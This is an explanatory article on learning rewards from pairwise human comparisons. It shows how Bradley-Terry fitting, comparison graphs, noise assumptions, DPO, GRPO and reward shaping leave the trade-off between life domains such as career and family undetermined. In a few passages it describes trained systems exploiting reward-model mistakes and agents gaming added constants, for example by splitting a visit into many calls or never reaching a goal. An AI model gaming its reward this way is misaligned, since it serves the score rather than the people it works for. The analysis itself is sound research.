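# When comparison data cannot place different life domains on one scale

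## How rewards are learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on human judgments of the form "A is better than B". Developers collect many such judgments and fit a reward model, which gives every outcome or response a number, higher for what people prefer. They then train the system to produce outcomes or responses that score highly. RLHF is now a standard step in making chatbots, but its mathematics is much older and comes from psychology and the ranking of chess players.

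The rewards put everything that people judged on a single scale. But people may have mostly compared options within one area of life, such as work, family or health. They may have compared jobs with jobs and family arrangements with family arrangements, but rarely a job with a family arrangement. How developers compute the rewards determines whether such data can show how large a gain in one area makes up for a loss in another.

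### Why developers ask for comparisons

Many goals are hard to write down as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Most people would recognise success, but it is not clear how to express it as a function of the robot's sensors. The researchers therefore showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a computer game, and asked which clip was better. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which the researchers provided themselves in less than an hour.

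Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than scores, such as marks out of ten, mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. They also tested both kinds of signal with a program in place of the human judge. Learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores on the simulated robots, but neither had a consistent advantage on the computer games. The case for comparisons therefore rests more on what people find easy than on comparisons being better data in general.

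The reasoning is similar for language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators can usually tell which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an ideal one. Qualities such as tone or creativity also have no single correct answer to imitate. Lambert's textbook of the same title describes training on relative rankings as common practice, with absolute ratings mostly kept as extra information. Some annotation screens let people mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers have typically kept only which answer was preferred when fitting the reward model. The standard method then infers how much better answer A is than answer B from how often people choose A.

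In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people could answer that two clips were equally good or that they were unable to compare them. The researchers recorded the first answer as an even split and left the second out of the database. Leaving it out seems harmless when a clip is merely confusing. But if people tend to give up on comparisons between different areas of life, the same rule would remove the judgments that connect those areas.

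### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them start from the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The formula is simpler in log-odds. The log-odds of choosing A over B are the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B, and they equal A's reward minus B's reward. If people choose A 73 times out of 100, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so A's reward is about one unit higher than B's. If they choose A 88 times out of 100, the odds are about 7.3 to 1 and the difference is about two units. An even split gives a difference of zero. Only differences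 in reward have meaning, so developers set the zero point by convention.

Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley-Terry model for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen ways of deriving it. One, by I. J. Good, starts from the idea that odds should multiply along a chain. If the odds for A over B and for B over C are both 2.7 to 1, then the odds for A over C should be 2.7 times 2.7, or 7.3 to 1. In log-odds, each step is about one unit, and the two steps add up to two. The model therefore predicts that 88% of people will choose A over C, even if nobody has ever been able to compare them.

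The Bradley–Terry model describes all 190 possible pairs of twenty outcomes with only nineteen free numbers. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that some patterns of choice do not fit the model. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices.

### Where the randomness comes from

The model can estimate the size of a preference only if people's choices vary. If everybody chose the promotion over the old job every time, and no other comparisons limited the estimate, the best-fitting difference between the two would be infinite. The data would then show which option people preferred, but not by how much. The usual explanation for the variation comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. Each option has a true strength, which a person perceives with some error each time, and the person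 picks whichever option seems stronger. Thurstone assumed that the errors follow a normal distribution. If they instead follow the Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two versions usually produce very similar fits, so the choice of distribution seldom matters.

On this account, a reward difference measures how strongly people prefer one option relative to the noise in their choices. When the difference is one unit, people still choose the weaker option by mistake 27% of the time. A difference can look small because people care little about it or because they find the options hard to judge, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

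Real answers vary for other reasons as well. People make mistakes even when one option is far better, which the formula does not allow for. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that 10% of answers are random. People also disagree with one another. When 73% of answers favour A, each annotator may be choosing A 73% of the time, or 73% of annotators may always choose A while the rest always choose B. The basic model treats both cases alike. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against reading a pooled score as a neutral "human preference", because the score also depends on whom the developers sampled and how they modelled the answers. The lecture slides *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* note that even one person's answers can shift with context and with how the question is framed.

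### Fitting the reward model and using it

A statistician could estimate a separate reward for each outcome on a short list, but a chatbot can produce an endless variety of text, so developers need a model that takes a text and returns a number. They usually take an existing language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. For each pair that people judged, the program computes both rewards, converts their difference into a probability with the formula above, and adjusts the model to make the choice people made more probable. Liu and colleagues describe a simple version of this as logistic regression on differences, a routine statistical method.

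A pair changes the model more when the model gave the human's choice a lower probability. The update to the reward difference is proportional to one minus that probability, so it is proportional to 0.5 if the probability was 50% and to 0.12 if it was 88%. Pairs that the model already predicts correctly and confidently hardly change it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used this method to train a language model with 72 billion parameters on human judgments, each comparing two responses to one prompt. It went through the data once in batches of 256 judgments and found that longer training did not improve the result.

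The reward model then stands in for the human judges. The system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, the system tends to drift towards odd outputs that exploit mistakes in the reward model. Developers therefore maximise the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the system's behaviour departs from that of the model they started with. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures this departure, and τ sets how strict the penalty is. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the system directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

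Annotators ordinarily compare two answers to the same prompt. When the prompt asks for career advice, they choose between two pieces of career advice. One answer may also mention family, but the procedure does not require this.

### The comparison graph

Statisticians use a comparison graph to record which items have been compared. Each item is a point, and a line joins two items if people compared them at least once. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, also label each line with the number of comparisons, since fifty answers about a pair give more information than one.

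A graph has seven points. The four on the left are career outcomes: a promotion, the same job, a sideways move and a layoff. The three on the right are family outcomes: weekly contact, monthly contact, and contact only at holidays. Within each group, a line runs from each outcome to the next one listed, but no line joins a career outcome to a family outcome.

Each cluster is a component, a group of items connected to one another by chains of comparisons, but not to any item outside the group. In the left-hand component, nobody compared the promotion with the layoff, but we can find their difference by adding the differences along the chain that connects them. No chain connects the promotion to weekly contact. Fang and colleagues describe a connected graph as a necessary condition for ranking all the items together. If the graph isn't connected, each component can move up or down the scale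 as a block. A single judgment between a promotion and weekly contact, called a cross-domain link, would merge the two components.

Connections in the comparison graph also matter in practice, although they constrain a reward model that reads text less strictly than a list of separate items. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instruction-following answers. They also computed how well each training set's comparisons covered the differences between answers in the test. Two safety-focused datasets had poor coverage, and the models trained on them predicted 74% and 75% of the test choices. The model trained on a third dataset, with at least four times their coverage, reached 78%, even though it separated answers by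 smaller reward differences. The model trained on the dataset from which the test was drawn did best, at 82%. This evidence is suggestive rather than firm, because the study used only four datasets and the test labels came from another reward model, not people.

### A promotion and a family

Suppose a person has four options, each combining a job with a level of family contact. The job is either a promotion or their current job, and the contact is either weekly or monthly.

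A question can change only the job: would you rather have the promotion with weekly contact, or the same job with weekly contact? It can change only the contact: the same job with weekly contact, or the same job with monthly contact? Or it can trade one against the other: the promotion with monthly contact, or the same job with weekly contact? Only this last question makes the person give something up in one area to gain in the other, and so bears directly on the exchange rate, meaning how much improvement in one domain makes up for a given loss in another. (Setting the promotion with weekly contact against the same job with monthly contact also changes both, but there is no sacrifice in it and most people would answer without hesitation.)

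The trade-off question may seem unnecessary because a model can predict its answer from comparisons that change only one domain at a time. Suppose 88% of answers favour the promotion when contact stays fixed, and 73% favour weekly over monthly contact when the job stays fixed. In log-odds, the promotion is worth two units and the extra contact one. Subtracting gives the promotion with monthly contact a one-unit advantage over the current job with weekly contact, so the model predicts that 73% of answers would favour the promotion.

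The subtraction assumes that answers about jobs and answers about family contact are equally noisy, and there is no particular reason they should be. A salary and a title may be easier to judge than a year of fewer visits. If answers about contact are three times as noisy as answers about jobs, the 73% corresponds to three job units instead of one, and the prediction reverses, so the person would rather keep the old job and see the family every week. The data from the job questions and the contact questions would be the same in both cases. If people compared "a promotion" with "the same job" and family was never mentioned, the data would resemble the two clusters on the sheet of paper, and there would be no chain of comparisons to follow.

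We can use answers to trade-off questions to tell these cases apart if different areas of life share a common scale, which some philosophers doubt. Are there enough of these answers, and are they good enough, to determine the rewards in one area relative to those in another?

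## What stays undetermined when no judgment crosses domains

Suppose people never compare a career outcome with a family outcome. If each outcome is a separate item, no chain of comparisons connects the two groups. Adding the same constant to every family reward then leaves the fit unchanged, so the data cannot determine the gap between the groups. If each option instead combines a job with a level of family contact, chains of comparisons do connect the options, and no group of rewards can be shifted separately. The exchange rate between jobs and family contact is still in doubt because it depends on the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that people judge both with equal noise. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not solve either problem.

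### A constant that cancels

The gap takes one line of algebra. The model's prediction for a pair depends only on the difference between two rewards, and adding the same constant c to both leaves the difference alone:

$$(r(A) + c) - (r(B) + c) = r(A) - r(B)$$

When people compare outcomes only within the same domain, we can add one constant to the values of all the career outcomes and a different one to the values of all the family outcomes without changing the prediction for any pair that people judged.

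Take the seven outcomes from before and suppose the fit gives 4 to the promotion, 2 to the same job, 1 to the sideways move and 0 to the layoff. On the family side it gives 2 to weekly contact, 1 to monthly contact and 0 to contact only at holidays. Now add a constant to the three family rewards:

| Added to family rewards | Promotion | Weekly contact | Predicted share choosing weekly over monthly contact | Predicted share choosing the promotion over weekly contact |
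|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 73% | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 73% | 12% |

All three rows fit the answers equally well, no matter how many answers are collected. The rows differ only in how they compare items from different domains, and nobody was asked to make that comparison.

Within a component, a chain of comparisons fixes the difference in reward between any two items, so only a constant added to every reward in that component is undetermined. K components therefore leave K constants. Adding the same amount to every reward in all components changes no comparison, even between components, so one constant does not matter and K − 1 gaps between components remain undetermined. For example, five unconnected areas of life leave four gaps.

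Fang and colleagues describe this as a problem of identifiability. A model is identifiable if no two different lists of rewards produce the same choice probabilities. When the graph is connected, one extra condition, such as requiring the rewards to sum to zero, makes the model identifiable. The definition assumes the probabilities are known exactly, so identifiability does not depend on sample size. More answers within each domain will settle whether a promotion is worth 1.9 or 2.1 units more than the old job, but they will not determine how either job compares with outcomes in another domain.

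Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, work through a commercial example with cars and phones. It makes little sense to ask a shopper whether a phone is better than a make of car, so the comparison graph has two cliques, which are groups whose members are all compared with one another. Their model gives each shopper a separate set of rewards, with one free constant for cars and another for phones, so the gap between the two scales is undetermined for every shopper.

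Pooling the two kinds of data can still be worthwhile. Shoppers who agree about cars may also agree about phones, perhaps because they care about price or looks to the same degree, so answers about cars can help predict which phone a person will prefer. Those answers do not help predict whether the person would rather have the phone or the car.

### Where the number comes from when the data are silent

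A program has to return a number for every item, so something other than the comparisons must set the gap between cars and phones. From all the solutions that fit equally well, Negahban and colleagues pick the one in which each shopper's rewards average zero over the cars and zero over the phones. Taken literally, this would mean that an average car is worth exactly as much as an average phone, but it is harmless as long as nobody uses the result to choose between a car and a phone.

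A ridge penalty can introduce the same convention unnoticed. Statisticians often add this penalty, which is based on the sum of the squared rewards, to discourage large rewards. Fang and colleagues mention it as a way to guarantee a single finite solution whatever people answered. Adding the same amount to every reward in a component changes only the penalty, which is smallest when the component averages zero. A program with a ridge penalty therefore reports a definite exchange between careers and families even if it has no information about one.

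The model's prediction for a choice between domains depends on which outcomes are on the list. In the example, the career rewards average 1.75 and the family rewards average 1. After centring, the promotion stands at 2.25 and weekly contact at 1, so the model predicts that 78% of people would choose the promotion over weekly contact. Suppose people now also compare holiday contact with complete estrangement, and estrangement comes out five units below holiday contact. The family average falls to −0.5, weekly contact rises to 2.5, and the model predicts that only 44% would choose the promotion. (These figures ignore the slight shrinkage of differences that the penalty also causes.) The predicted choice has reversed even though nobody has given a new answer about the promotion or weekly contact.

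A Bayesian prior centred on zero works in much the same way. It can be sensible if the developer knows something about how the two areas compare. Otherwise the gap between them is arbitrary and comes from the software's defaults.

### Every prompt has a constant of its own

Ordinary comparison data for language models are extremely disconnected, because raters compare two answers to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) describes a typical public dataset, MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons across 5,323 prompts, with four annotations per comparison. If we treat each answer to each prompt as a separate item, no comparison links answers to different prompts, so the data have at least 5,323 components and at least 5,322 gaps. Adding a fifth annotation to every comparison would not remove any of these gaps.

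Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, write the freedom as

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and c(x) is any number that depends on the prompt alone. The rewards r and r′ rank the answers to each prompt identically. A system that only has to pick the best answer to the prompt in front of it never notices the constant. But if a good answer about careers scores 3 and a good answer about family scores 1, the training objective attaches no meaning to the difference.

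*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not require the two answers in a comparison to share a prompt, so developers who impose this restriction are following a convention.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how the missing constants affect selection in practice. They used HelpSteer, a dataset with four answers per prompt in which annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and trained otherwise identical reward models in three ways. One version learned each prompt's average rating and the differences between its answers. Another learned the same differences, but with the averages shuffled between prompts. A third learned only the differences, which, like comparisons, leave each prompt's constant undetermined. The researchers then pooled the answers to 1,123 new prompts and selected the 30% that each model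 scored highest.

At the larger model size (1.7 billion parameters), the version that had learned only differences was the best at ordering answers to the same prompt. It got 76.1% of pairs right, against 75.3% for the version that had learned the correct averages, but the answers it kept from the pool had an average rating 0.118 points lower. The usual test of a reward model counts correct choices within prompts, so the version that was worse at comparing answers across prompts would have scored higher.

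The constants in real reward models need not be random. The researchers also took six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average score for a set of reference answers to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the helpfulness of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two models that lost the most had both learned from pairwise preferences. Their constants had evidently carried useful information about which prompts had better answers, although the training objective did not require it. A model that reads text has to set the constants somehow, presumably from features that prompts share. These results don't show that it would set the constant between careers and families correctly, since helpfulness ratings contain no judgments about how much either is worth.

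### Bundles close the gap but leave the exchange rate

Bundles seem to get around the difficulty. For the person with four combinations of job and family contact, questions that change only the job and questions that change only the contact together join all four options into one component. For example, a job question links the promotion with monthly contact to the current job with monthly contact, and a contact question links that option to the current job with weekly contact.

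As before, 88% of answers favour the promotion (log-odds of 2) and 73% favour weekly over monthly contact (log-odds of 1). The model therefore scores the promotion with monthly contact one unit higher than no promotion with weekly contact.

A statistician would call these rewards identified, and under the model they are. But the one-unit lead rests on the assumption of equal noise. Set the noise in job answers to 1, and let answers about family contact be k times as noisy. Since log-odds measure value relative to noise, the observed log-odds of 1 for weekly contact then correspond to a value difference of k:

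| Noise in family answers relative to job answers | Value of the promotion | Value of weekly over monthly contact | Better bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Promotion with monthly contact, by 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Same job with weekly contact, by 1 |

The verdict reverses once family answers are more than twice as noisy as job answers, although the percentages are the same in every row.

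Unequal noise does not show up as a poor fit here. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that a single set of rewards can reproduce the log-odds on a connected graph if and only if those log-odds sum to zero around every loop. The four bundles form one loop. Going around it, we gain 2 for the promotion over the same job and 1 for weekly over monthly contact, then lose 2 and 1 on the way back. The sum is zero whatever the value of k, so the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly even when its exchange rate is wrong.

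A direct trade-off question does distinguish the rows. If people choose between the promotion with monthly contact and the same job with weekly contact, the majority choice shows whether k is above or below two. Noise of this kind pulls the percentages towards 50% but does not change which option wins. To find the exchange rate itself, a developer can vary the promotion's salary until the answers split evenly. At that point the two bundles are worth the same, however noisy the answers are.

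### What people's order of preference can fix

The exchange rate depends on people's mistakes because, without mistakes, single-domain answers show only which option is better, not by how much. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices don't show which preference is stronger.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result about risk. An agent can take a safe option with a reward of 0, or a gamble with even odds of losing 10 or winning some positive amount. The gamble is the better choice if the win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, a person who makes no mistakes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so even infinitely many of their comparisons of the three outcomes would leave the right action unknown.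 When people do make mistakes, how often they make them shows the relative sizes of the rewards.

Another solution, suggested by Knox and colleagues, is to ask people to judge the agent's decisions rather than the outcomes. Someone who says that taking a gamble was a mistake has weighed the possible win against the possible loss, which is itself a trade-off judgment. In their model, this method works even if people's judgments contain no errors.

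In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey set out additive conjoint measurement, the general theory of what such judgments can do. They asked when a ranking of bundles is enough to give each part of a bundle a number, so that the better bundle always has the higher sum. Their method uses a fixed change in one domain to measure changes in the other. Suppose a person finds a salary of 56,000 with monthly contact exactly as good as 50,000 with weekly contact, and 63,000 with monthly contact exactly as good as 56,000 with weekly contact. The increases from 50,000 to 56,000 and from 56,000 to 63,000 then have equal value, because each makes up for the same loss of contact. Repeating the procedure divides the salary scale into steps of equal value, each worth as much as the extra contact.

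The method works only if the rankings meet certain conditions. The person must be able to rank any two bundles consistently, the options must be graded finely enough to find a match, and no improvement may be infinitely better than another. The central condition, double cancellation, tests whether the values add up. Call the job levels A, B and C and the contact levels x, y and z. If A with x is at least as good as B with y, and B with z is at least as good as C with x, then A with z must be at least as good as C with y. This follows from adding the two inequalities, because B and x appear on both sides and cancel.

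When the conditions hold, the numbers for jobs and for contact are fixed except for a zero point in each domain and one unit that both share. Answers about single domains can't establish that shared unit. If we multiply the job numbers by ten and leave the contact numbers alone, the rankings within each domain stay the same, but the exchange rate between jobs and contact changes by a factor of ten. Luce and Tukey's result therefore requires people to make many trade-offs between the two, though it requires no assumption about noise.

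### Reward, attention and defaults

Real people do not report exact matches, and their answers to trade-off questions are noisy too. Xing's paper shows how much can still go wrong. It models the log-odds of each choice as

$$\text{log-odds} = \text{default} + \text{attention} \times \text{reward difference}$$

Attention measures how well the person detects the difference that matters, and it can vary from pair to pair. The default is a tendency to favor one option for reasons unrelated to its reward, such as its position on the screen or its familiar format.

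Choice rates alone cannot separate rewards, attention and defaults. Xing shows that for any rewards and any levels of attention, we can choose defaults that reproduce the observed percentages exactly. If we rule out defaults, the rewards must agree with the majority on each pair, but their sizes remain open. A 73% preference for weekly contact could come from full attention to a difference of 1, one-third attention to a difference of 3, or one-tenth attention to a difference of 10. We cannot distinguish these cases by using a larger reward model or collecting more answers of the same kind.

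This result describes what follows without further assumptions, and some assumptions are mild. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, attention only rescales all the rewards, which is harmless. That may be a reasonable approximation for a set of questions about jobs. But to get an exchange rate from single-domain answers, a developer has to assume that attention is equal across domains, and nothing in those answers supports that assumption.

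Uneven attention can mislead even when people do compare across domains. Xing gives an example with three options, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose A is a family outcome and B and C are jobs. People find the two jobs easy to tell apart, so 88% choose B over C. They find it hard to weigh a family outcome against a job, so only 60% choose A over B and 60% choose A over C. The majority is right about every pair, but if a developer collects equal numbers of answers about each pair and fits the Bradley-Terry model, it ranks B above A. This happens because B's wide margin over C outweighs A's narrow margin over B. The loop test would expose the conflict, since the log-odds do not sum to zero, but developers can fit the model without running the test.

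Defaults can be harder to spot. People might lean towards family whenever a question sets it against work, because that seems the respectable answer. If the lean is equally strong in every such question, the fitted model raises all the family rewards by the same amount. The model still fits perfectly, and the lean looks the same as a different value for the gap. An even split between two bundles would then no longer show that they are worth the same.

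Economists have met the same obstacle. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) notes that inferring preferences from noisy choices requires assumptions about the noise, and shows that response times can replace them. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better. In data that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time on a single trial gave a little information about the size of the difference, more than the choice itself, which gave almost none.

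Response times have been less useful for language-model data so far. When Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref's annotation times as a sign of how strong each preference was, the reward model scored 47% on the benchmark RewardBench 2, against 53% for ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The times may have been a poor signal because they included writing justifications and other extra work. The researchers also compared times only within groups of comparisons by the same annotator with texts of similar length, since some people read faster and some texts take longer. An exchange rate between domains would require comparing times between groups. A developer would have to assume that two-second answers about jobs and about family contact reflect equally strong preferences, which seems hard to check without asking people to trade one against the other.

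## When the missing gap changes what an AI does

A missing gap between two domains matters when a system can influence which situations arise, for example by suggesting what someone should do in the evening. It does no harm in a chatbot that only picks the best answer to each prompt.

### Choosing between answers to one prompt

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the prompt constant c(x) is harmless here, because reward functions that differ only by such a constant lead to the same optimal policy. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible answer to a prompt. They call such reward functions equivalent.

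This follows from the usual training objective, the average reward minus τ times the divergence from the starting model. The policy that maximises it is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

Here π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Adding c(x) to the rewards multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, τ is 1, and the rewards are 2 and 1. The best policy then gives the first answer 73% of the time, and the same is true if the rewards are 102 and 101.

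Direct preference optimization (DPO) relies on this cancellation. Computing Z(x) would require adding up a term for every possible text. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, and developers can train the policy on these comparisons without computing it.

The result holds only if the prompts come from outside, so that no policy can change how often each constant counts, and if all answers to a prompt receive the same constant. An agent that plans a person's time can violate both conditions.

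### Subtracting the average

Equivalent rewards share an optimal policy, but a training algorithm may still behave differently with each of them during training. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) shows that this happens with PPO, which most developers then used for RLHF. PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and makes an answer more likely if its reward is higher than predicted. This network has to learn the constant added to each prompt's rewards, so two reward models with identical information about preferences can produce different chatbots.

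Wu and colleagues proposed an algorithm that samples two answers to a prompt and uses only the difference between their rewards. It achieved higher rewards than PPO for the same departure from the starting model. But it also dropped the second network and treated each answer as a whole instead of word by word, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from removing the constant.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the constant by sampling a group of answers to each question, 64 in that work. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), four attempts at a maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so training makes the two correct attempts more likely and the two wrong ones less likely.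 Scores of 11, 10, 10 and 11 would average 10.5 and produce the same update. A related method compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that the two methods differ only by a fixed factor before any division by the standard deviation.

Subtracting the mean removes the zero point of reward, and dividing by the standard deviation removes its unit. If we multiply all the rewards for one prompt by ten, GRPO makes the same update. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that with groups of two answers, the update depends only on which answer has the higher reward. A trivial improvement in advice about family then influences training as much as a large improvement in advice about careers. The best answer to each prompt stays the same, but GRPO discards the information about the size of improvements that an exchange rate requires.

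### One free evening

Suppose an assistant is planning a person's one free evening. Helping the person prepare for an interview has a reward of 1.2 and arranging a family visit has a reward of 0.8, so the assistant suggests preparing for the interview. If people never compared career outcomes with family outcomes, adding the same constant to every family reward fits the data equally well. Adding 1 raises the visit's reward to 1.8, and any constant above 0.4 is enough to make the assistant suggest the visit instead.

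Both suggestions answer the same prompt, but only one receives the constant, so it does not cancel, and GRPO does not remove it. Without the constant, the two suggestions average 1.0 and the interview is 0.2 above the average. With it, they average 1.5 and the interview is 0.3 below. After division by the standard deviation, the interview gets +1 without the constant and −1 with it, so the training signal changes sign but stays the same size.

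DPO has the same difficulty, even though it has no separate reward model. If no annotator has compared a career suggestion with a family suggestion, the comparisons do not determine how often the assistant should make each. The penalty for departing from the starting model makes the reversal less abrupt. With τ at 0.5 and a starting model that makes both suggestions equally often, the best policy suggests the interview 69% of the time without the constant and 23% with it.

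With several evenings to fill, the constant determines how the person's time is divided. Suppose there are three free evenings, three career tasks that score 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3, and three family tasks that score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The assistant picks the three tasks with the highest scores:

| Added to family rewards | Career evenings | Family evenings |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
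| 2 | 0 | 3 |

The order of tasks within each domain is the same in every row, so a developer who tested the assistant only on single-domain questions would find no difference between the four versions.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much this kind of allocation matters when selecting answers from many prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers. They also examined why the original scores fell short of the best possible selection. Taking too many answers from some prompts and too few from others lost 0.36 to 0.48 rating points, roughly ten times the 0.035 to 0.055 lost by putting answers to the same prompt in the wrong order. Both losses probably include some noise because only one annotator rated each answer. The prompts were also ordinary chatbot requests, not areas of life.

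### When one action leads to another

When an agent collects rewards over many steps, adding a constant to the reward for every family outcome changes its total by that constant times the number of family outcomes it brings about. This number depends on what the agent does, so the constant generally changes the best policy. With a constant of +1, the agent might replace one long visit with five short calls to collect the constant five times. With a constant of −1, the visit worth 0.8 scores −0.2, so the agent would leave the evening empty if that scores zero.

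Knox and colleagues describe the same effect for a constant added to the reward at every step. When people compare clips of equal length, the constant adds the same amount to both and cancels. In their example, an agent loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal, so the best policy is the shortest route. With 2 points added per step, the agent gains 1 point each step and does best by never reaching the goal. In their grid-world tests, the standard way of learning rewards performed "catastrophically poorly" without a correction for this, with both real and simulated preferences.

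*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one such correction. Developers add endless further steps after the task ends, each with a reward of zero. This gives the learning algorithm a fixed zero to measure the other steps against. It does not show how a family outcome compares with a career outcome, because that would require a reference point that both domains share.

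Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change what an AI does if all its possible plans have the same number of steps. The family constant would also make no difference if every plan contained exactly two family evenings. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much broader exception, called potential-based shaping.

They were studying a practical problem. Developers often add bonuses for progress to help an agent learn faster, and a badly designed bonus can change what the agent learns to do. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recall an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start. To avoid this, Ng and colleagues give every state s a number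 Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones, and equals 1 if they count the same. In Klassen's simplified bicycle example, γ is 1, every move loses 1 point, and a forward move earns a bonus of 3. Going forward therefore gains 2 points and going back loses 1, so the agent can collect points without limit by repeating the two moves. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each state, the backward move loses an extra 3. The round trip then loses 2 points, the same as without a bonus.

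*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains why this works on any path. When we add up the bonuses with γ equal to 1, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the last state's potential minus the first state's. The agent does not choose where it starts, so the first state's potential cannot affect its decisions. The last state's potential could, so *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires it to be zero wherever a task can end.

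The family constant breaks this rule. If the evening ends with either interview preparation or a visit, both endings must have a potential of zero, but the constant adds 1 to the visit alone. Under shaping, the assistant could receive 1 point for putting a visit in the calendar only if it lost that point by the end of the visit. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless we know more about the environment, any change beyond shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number can alter the best policy.

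The harmless prompt constant is a case of shaping. *From r to Q* (2024) extends the analysis of DPO to answers that a model writes one piece at a time. In that setting, equivalent rewards differ by potential-based shaping, provided that both answers in a comparison start from the same prompt and run to the end. The potential at the end is zero, so shaping changes an answer's total reward only by the potential at the prompt.

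In a long conversation, the assistant has no influence over the first message, but its replies influence what the person writes next and therefore which constants are added to its later scores. If a reward model scores every reply and happens to add a higher constant for questions about family, training will favour replies that turn the conversation towards family. Subtracting the average score over many conversations with the same first message does not prevent this, because some of those conversations turn to family and others do not.

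### Which uses tolerate which ambiguity

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), data that leave several reward functions open are still good enough for a particular use if all of those functions give the same result. Suppose one function adds nothing to the family rewards and another adds 1. Both lead to the same choice of how to prepare for an interview, but they lead to different choices about whether to spend the evening preparing.

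The best policy in a fixed environment stays the same if we apply potential-based shaping, multiply all rewards by a positive number, or change the rewards of situations that the agent can never reach. If a policy deliberately keeps some randomness, shaping still doesn't change it, but multiplication does, because larger rewards make it choose the best action more consistently. The same is true of a chatbot trained with the usual penalty, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ.

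Skalse and colleagues also show that comparisons between complete courses of action can be enough to find the best policy if people's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If people make no mistakes, the comparisons may not be enough, as with the gamble that Knox and colleagues describe. The positive result also assumes that people compare every possible pair infinitely often, including pairs in which one course of action is better for a career and the other is better for a family. When those comparisons are missing, the result does not guarantee that the best policy can be found.

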